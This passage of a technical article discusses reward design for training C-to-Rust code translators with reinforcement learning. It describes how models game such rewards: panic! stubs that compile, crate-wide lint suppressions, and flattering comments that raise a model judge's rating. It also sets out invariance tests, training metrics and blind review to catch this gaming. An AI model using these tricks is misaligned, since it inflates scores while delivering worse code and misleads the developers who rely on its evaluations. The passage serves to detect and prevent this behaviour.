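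A model can write the reference instead. Zhao and colleagues prompted the judge to produce its own answer before comparing the two programs, much as the TRACTOR raters first agree on a skilled translation. Their judges were still easy to sway, so this step isn't enough by itself. Moon and colleagues similarly had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict. For incorrect programs, the average effect of the surface changes fell from 8.4 points to 4.1, but accuracy on the unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

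Using a judge from another model family removes the risk that a model favours code that resembles its own. It also gives a translator less chance to exploit the quirks of the judge it trained against. But it won't catch mistakes that all the judges share, or anything the rubric omits. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a panel of judges from three companies still preferred the worse answers when it followed the rubric.

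That failure was discovered because the same kinds of judges also compared the answers without a rubric. An evaluator can do the same with translations by asking a judge which of two versions an experienced Rust programmer would rather maintain. This question is too vague, and the judge's answers too easily swayed, to serve as the reward, but if the answers start to contradict the rubric scores, people should read the code.

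## Combining the scores into one reward and testing it

The repairs described so far fix one score at a time, but a training algorithm needs a single number for each translation. That number also has to cover correctness, which changes the incentives because redesigning a program often breaks it, while a cosmetic rewrite rarely does.

### What published systems reward

DepTrans, the translator presented in *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment*, uses a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several translations of the same C code, and the algorithm favours those that score above the group's average. The reward adds two terms with equal weight:

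*R* = 1 / (1 + *E*) + *A*

*E* is the number of compiler errors. For 2,370 of the training samples, which are single functions with tests, *A* is the share of unit tests passed. Another 310 samples come from larger repositories where the tests can't run, so *A* is CodeBLEU, a formula for similarity to a reference translation. The reward doesn't measure idiomaticity directly, but CodeBLEU may reward some idiomatic habits because the references come from projects in which one organisation maintains both a C and a Rust version.

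The researchers also trained the model with other weights and tested each version on 145 samples:

| Weight of compilation : weight of *A* | Compiles | Correct | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 97.9% | 0.0% | 45.9 |
| 0 : 1 | 58.6% | 39.8% | 65.8 |
| 1 : 1 | 60.7% | 43.5% | 65.4 |
| 1 : 2 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 66.5 |

With compilation as the only goal, the model learned to write trivial functions, such as ones that just call `panic!`, so almost all of its output compiled but none of it worked. This gaming was observed in a C-to-Rust training run, although the reward was for compiling rather than for idiomatic code. A reward based only on Clippy's default lints, which ignore `panic!`, would probably have the same weakness.

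Even the balanced reward gives such stubs partial credit. On a function with tests, a stub earns 1 for compiling and 0 for the tests, while a real translation with one compiler error earns only 0.5. On the repository samples, going by the CodeBLEU averages in the table, a stub would earn about 1.46 and a real translation with one error about 1.15. The balanced run still produced the most correct translations, so the model evidently didn't get stuck writing stubs.

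Doubling the weight of *A* raised CodeBLEU slightly and lowered correctness by about four of the 145 samples. The model could have been learning to resemble the references in ways that made its code work less often, though the drop is small.

TRAVEL, from *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, also uses GRPO. Half of its reward comes from running the translation on five inputs that a language model wrote and comparing the output with the C program's. This half is −1 if the code doesn't compile or fails every test, and otherwise equals the share of tests passed. The other half is a learned score for the model's reasoning and translation. To train the scoring model, the researchers searched through many chains of reasoning for each C function and rated each chain by whether it led to Rust that passed the tests, so this half also depends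 on tests.

TRAVEL introduces idiomatic Rust through the prompts used in that search. These prompts include rules such as returning an `Option` where the C code returns a null pointer, and the model learns from the results before reinforcement learning begins.

Removing either half of the reward lowered correctness for all three trained models. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, translated 55.9% of programs correctly after training on the learned score alone, compared with 57.9% before any reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence against learned scores, because the difference is ten programs out of 515 and the two larger models improved under the same conditions. The paper reports no gaming.

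Outside C-to-Rust translation, some researchers do reward lint results. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, trained a small model to write Python with these weights:

| Part of the reward | General Python | Robot programs |
|---|---|---|
| unit tests | 0.7 | none |
| robot simulator | none | 0.8 |
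| Ruff, a Python linter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| valid syntax | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| similarity of data flow to a reference | 0.1 | none |

The model's success rate on a set of short Python tasks rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. But the researchers didn't train a version without the Ruff term or report how many warnings the model's code had before and after training, so their results can't show whether that term helped, did nothing or was gamed. The researchers call for studies that separate the effects of the reward's parts.

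Their method also assigns each lint penalty to the text that caused it, where the tool can locate it. This speeds up learning, but in C-to-Rust translation it could favour cosmetic rewrites. A redundant `return` is easier to locate than an output parameter, which involves the signature, the body and every caller.

*BitsAI-Fix* (2025) describes a model trained to repair lint errors. The correctness part of its reward is zero if the repaired code doesn't compile, and the model loses points for submitting more than one patch for an error. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) comes closer to combining a linter with a judge. Its reward for components written with React, a library for web interfaces, mixes static analysis with ratings from language and vision models. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) cites several Python analysers, including the linter Pylint.

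None of these systems rewards Clippy's findings.

### A worked reward

Suppose a developer combines tests, Clippy and a model judge as follows. If the translation compiles and passes its tests, the reward is

*R* = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − *w*/40) + 0.25 × (*J* − 1)/4

and otherwise it is 0. Here *w* is the number of Clippy warnings per thousand lines of C, with anything above 40 counted as 40, and *J* is the judge's rating from 1 to 5. A perfect translation earns 1.

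Three ways of translating the same program might then compare like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Translation | *w* | *J* | Reward if it passes | Chance of passing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| literal | 40 | 2 | 0.5625 | 100% | 0.5625 |
| cosmetic | 0 | 4 | 0.9375 | 100% | 0.9375 |
| restructured | 4 | 5 | 0.975 | 60% | 0.585 |

The restructured version keeps a few warnings because good code often does, as Rustine's safe loops did.

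The restructured translation earns slightly more reward than the cosmetic one when it passes, but it fails 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns more on average, so restructuring would have to pass 96% of the time to match the cosmetic version.

Suppose the scorer removes suppressions before counting warnings and hides comments from the judge. The cosmetic version falls to *w* = 40 and *J* = 2, so its reward is 0.5625, the same as the literal version's. Restructuring now gets the highest reward, but only by 0.0225, and it loses that lead if its pass rate drops below 58%.

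Picking the best of many candidates works differently, because one success is enough. If five candidates are restructured and each has an independent 60% chance of passing, there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. Even without the repairs, a passing candidate then beats the cosmetic version by 0.975 to 0.9375. That margin is small enough that if the judge gives the cosmetic version a 5 instead of a 4, the cosmetic version earns 1 and wins.

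### How often restructuring breaks the code

The best published evidence of the downsides of restructuring comes from the two phases of *SACTOR*, unidiomatic translation and idiomatic refinement. In both phases, the system handles one function, type or global variable at a time and tests each one before continuing.

The researchers ran it with GPT-4o on 50 projects from CRust-Bench, a collection of C projects with tests. On average, 85% of a project's functions passed the unidiomatic phase. Only the 32 projects whose functions had all passed went on to the idiomatic phase. For those 32, the average success rate fell from 100% to 52%, and only eight had every function translated idiomatically.

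The drop was much smaller for short programs. On two sets of 100 small programs, GPT-4o's successes fell from 84 to 80 and from 84 to 79. The drop also depends on the model. All 77 functions in libogg, a media library, passed the unidiomatic phase, but 53% passed the idiomatic phase with GPT-4o and 78% with GPT-5.

In the worked example, a pass rate of 52% would give restructuring an average reward of 0.507, so the literal translation would score higher even after the repairs. At 78%, the average would be 0.76, and restructuring would easily score higher. On the small programs, about 95% of GPT-4o's working translations still worked after restructuring, just short of the 96% needed under the unrepaired reward.

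Some of the translations that fail SACTOR's tests are correct. An idiomatic function usually has a different signature from its C original, so the C tests can't call it directly. SACTOR generates an adapter between them, partly by rule and partly with a language model, and a faulty adapter can make a correct translation fail. The figures therefore overstate how often restructuring breaks a translation.

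However, a false failure lowers the reward as much as a real one. False failures mainly affect redesigned code, because a cosmetic rewrite that keeps the C signature needs little or no adapter. Better adapters may therefore improve idiomatic translation as much as a better style score would.

The rewritten functions also averaged 0.28 lint alerts each, compared with 2.96 before rewriting. But the lower figure comes from a smaller set of projects and leaves out functions that couldn't be rewritten. Reports of a lint rate like this should include the pass rate.

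### Weights and gates

Changing the weights doesn't fix a flawed score. For the reward in the worked example, the next table shows the pass rate at which restructuring starts to beat the cosmetic version, as the weight on passing the tests varies. Clippy and the judge split the remaining weight equally.

| Share of the reward for passing tests | Pass rate needed, original scores | Pass rate needed, repaired scores |
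|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 83% |

With the original scores, restructuring is worthwhile only if it succeeds almost every time, whatever the weights are. Once the scores are repaired, giving style more weight makes restructuring worthwhile at a much lower success rate, but it also increases the reward for any trick the repairs missed.

A small style weight may seem like a safe compromise, but under GRPO it can have a large effect. DepTrans and TRAVEL both use the usual formula, which takes a candidate's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight translations in a group pass the tests and are otherwise equal, and one of them also silences its warnings and earns a bonus *d*. The average rises by *d*/8, the standard deviation is *d*√7/8, and the adjusted score of the silenced translation is

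(*d* − *d*/8) / (*d*√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.65

When only the lint term separates the candidates in a group, its weight cancels out, so a term worth 0.01 pushes the model towards gaming the lint count as hard as one worth 0.25. This happens more often as the model improves and whole groups pass their tests.

A trainer can avoid this by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation. The method of Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues is less prone to this problem because it uses the PPO algorithm, which doesn't rescale rewards among several answers to the same prompt.

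The worked reward has a gate, so a translation earns nothing for style unless it passes the tests. Without the gate, a stub with no warnings and fluent documentation could earn up to 0.5. DepTrans's reward has no gate, so stubs earn half the full reward.

A strict gate also has a drawback. A redesign that passes 19 of 20 tests earns the same as one that doesn't compile, and if every candidate in a group fails, the algorithm learns nothing from that group. Multiplying the whole reward by the share of tests passed gives partial credit instead. The redesign in the worked example, which passes 95% of its tests, would then earn 0.926, and a stub that passes none would still earn nothing. The strict gate should still apply when choosing which translations to use, since code that fails a test isn't finished.

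A gate can catch only the errors its tests detect. While building its dataset, DepTrans removed the body of each function in turn, reran the tests, and counted the function as covered if a test failed. Anyone training a translator can do the same, preferably replacing each body with one that compiles and returns a default value. If the tests still pass, a stub of that function would get through the gate.

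### Thresholds, or no style reward at all

The style part of the reward can also be a threshold. For example, a translation could earn 0.5 for passing the tests and another 0.5 if it also has at most 10 warnings per thousand lines and a rating of at least 4. With repaired scores, the cosmetic version then earns 0.5 and restructuring averages 0.6, a wider margin than under the continuous reward. The pass rate at which restructuring matches the cosmetic version drops from 58% to 50%.

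A threshold also removes the incentive to fix the last few warnings, which are often ones that good code triggers too. Once every candidate in a group meets the threshold, they all get the same style reward.

But a threshold doesn't reward partial progress. A half-finished redesign with 15 warnings and a rating of 3 would get 0.78 under the continuous reward but only 0.5 under the threshold, the same as a literal translation. A model that can't yet produce complete redesigns would therefore get no extra reward for attempting them. And if the scores can be gamed, the cosmetic version meets the threshold and gets the full reward. It seems sensible to begin with a continuous reward and move to a threshold once the model regularly produces complete redesigns, though nobody appears to have tested this for Rust.

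The other option is to leave idiomaticity out of the reward and check it only in review, as DepTrans and TRAVEL effectively do. The scores then stay more trustworthy because the translator wasn't trained to raise them.

Training can change style even when the reward leaves it out, so developers still have to measure it. On 100 functions from Huawei's own code, reinforcement learning with TRAVEL raised the share of translations containing unsafe code from 10% to 19% for one model. The share fell for the other two models, from 11% to 5% and from 7% to 3%.

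Training examples can teach style without a style reward. On TRAVEL's main benchmark, 3.1% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's translations contained unsafe code with a simple prompt, and none did after supervised training on examples from the rule-guided search. Unsafe code is only one aspect of style, but the same approach could teach a model to return an `Option` instead of a status code. Examples can have cosmetic flaws too, but people can inspect a fixed set of them before training, which they can't do with everything a model will try when trained on a reward.

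This is the safer default given how little evidence there is. A developer can add a style term later, once it passes the tests below.

### Before training: edits that should not raise the score

An invariance test checks that a score stays the same when only irrelevant things change. For an idiomaticity reward, it can work like this:

1. Collect about 50 working translations, some literal and some well designed.
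2. Score each one several times without changing it. The variation is the judge's noise.
3. Make edited copies with a crate-wide `allow` attribute, comments that praise the code, or new names for local variables. Then make a copy with all three.
4. Run the tests on every copy to confirm that it still works.
5. Score the copies and record the average change and the share of copies whose score rose.
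6. Do the same for real improvements, such as replacing a status code and an output parameter with an `Option`.

The real improvements are necessary because a score that never changes would pass every other step. They also provide a scale for judging the unwanted changes. Suppose the literal translations average 30 warnings and a rating of 2, which gives a reward of 0.625 in the worked example. The results might look like this:

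| Edit | *w* | *J* | Reward | Gain | Gain as a share of a real redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 2.0 | 0.625 | | |
| `allow` attribute | 0 | 2.0 | 0.813 | 0.188 | 54% |
| praise in comments | 30 | 2.6 | 0.663 | 0.038 | 11% |
| new variable names | 30 | 2.2 | 0.638 | 0.013 | 4% |
| all three edits | 0 | 2.9 | 0.869 | 0.244 | 70% |
| real redesign | 4 | 5.0 | 0.975 | 0.350 | 100% |

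These numbers are invented as well, but a result like this would rule out using the reward. One line of text earns over half as much as a redesign and can't break the program. After the reward is repaired, none of the edits should change the score by more than the noise, apart from any separate rating for names.

A fixed list of edits finds only the tricks someone thought of. To find others, a developer can ask a language model to raise the score as far as possible without changing any function signature, then read the highest-scoring attempts. Some will contain real improvements to function bodies, and the rest will show tricks that a translator trained on this reward might learn.

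DepTrans's compilation-only run suggests also testing each part of the reward by training a small model on it alone. The model's output would show what that part encourages when the other parts don't constrain it. Training on the lint term alone would also provide some of the missing evidence about how a C-to-Rust translator games Clippy.

### During training: what to track

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee that a score will hold up over thousands of updates. Every 20 steps or so, the developer can have the current model translate a fixed set of programs that are not in the training data, and record:

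- suppressions per thousand lines of C, of every kind
- comments as a share of all lines
- the share of functions that consist of little more than `panic!` or `todo!`
- surviving C structure, such as output parameters and status codes
- the share of functions whose signature differs in design from the C original
- the gap between the training judge's rating and that of a held-out judge, which has no part in the reward

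Language models write some `allow` attributes and comments anyway, so the starting model's counts are the baseline. If the reward ignores both, the counts should stay roughly level. A steady rise suggests that the attributes or comments still affect the score somehow, perhaps through a type of comment that the scorer doesn't remove.

In the worked example, the share of redesigned signatures is the figure most likely to reveal the problem. If it falls from 30% to 5% while the reward climbs, the translator has stopped attempting redesigns because too many of them fail. The lint count and test results would not show this, since both would be improving.

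Separating translations that pass the tests from those that fail helps the developer see whether the model needs better style or better adapters. If redesigns fail often, the passing translations will look more C-like than the model's attempts as a whole.

The developer should decide in advance what will stop the run, for example three checks in a row in which the gap between the two judges' scores grows. The held-out judge also loses its value if the developer keeps choosing the version of the model that it rates highest, because this can favour versions whose faults that judge misses.

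### After training: blind review

In the end, people have to read some of the code. The fairest comparison uses translations from three models: the starting model, one trained with the style reward, and one trained the same way on tests alone. Without the tests-only model, nobody can tell whether changes in the code came from the style reward or from ordinary training on correctness.

A review might use 60 randomly chosen C functions and each translator's version of them. Reviewers see the C source and the Rust in random order, without knowing which translator wrote it or what score it received. The sample should include functions whose translation failed the tests, because leaving them out would hide how often restructuring breaks the code. The report should also give each translator's pass rate.

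At least two people should rate every translation independently, and the report should give their level of agreement. Suppose two reviewers decide whether the translator redesigned the C interface in each of 60 translations. Both say yes to 24 and no to 27. Of the other nine, one reviewer says yes to five and the other says yes to the remaining four. They agree on 85%, but given how often each says yes, they would agree on about 50% by chance. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. If kappa is much lower, the reviewers need a clearer definition before anyone can use their ratings to judge the translator.

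The next step is to compare the ratings with the reward. Suppose the style reward raises the average score by 0.2 over the tests-only model, while the reviewers' average rating rises by 0.1 on a five-point scale. If the differences between paired ratings have a standard deviation of 1, 60 pairs give a margin of error of about 0.25, so the reviewers may have seen a slight improvement or none. Detecting a 0.1 improvement would take about 400 pairs.

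A small review can still show that a large rise in the score came without a comparably large change in the code. It can also help reviewers find new ways of gaming the score, especially if they finish by reading the ten highest-scoring translations next to the C source. This last reading should no longer be blind, because its aim is to find out what earned the points.

The most useful signs from all three stages, with the check to try first:

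| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings fall suddenly but signatures stay the same | suppression or small local edits | remove suppressions, recount, and list which lints disappeared |
| Nearly everything compiles but few tests pass | stubs | search for `panic!` and `todo!`, and make the style reward depend on the tests |
| The training judge's ratings rise and the held-out judge's don't | the translator has learned to write for one judge | rate the code again without comments and with neutral names |
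| The reward rises while redesigned signatures become rarer | redesigns fail too often to pay off | compare pass rates for redesigned and C-like code, then inspect the failed adapters |
| Every candidate passes its tests but the style keeps shifting | GRPO is magnifying small differences in the score | look at the spread of rewards within each group |
| Tests pass but the program fails in real use | the tests miss some functions | replace function bodies with default values and rerun the tests |
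| The score rises and blind reviewers see no improvement | a trick that the other checks don't cover | read the highest-scoring translations next to the C source |
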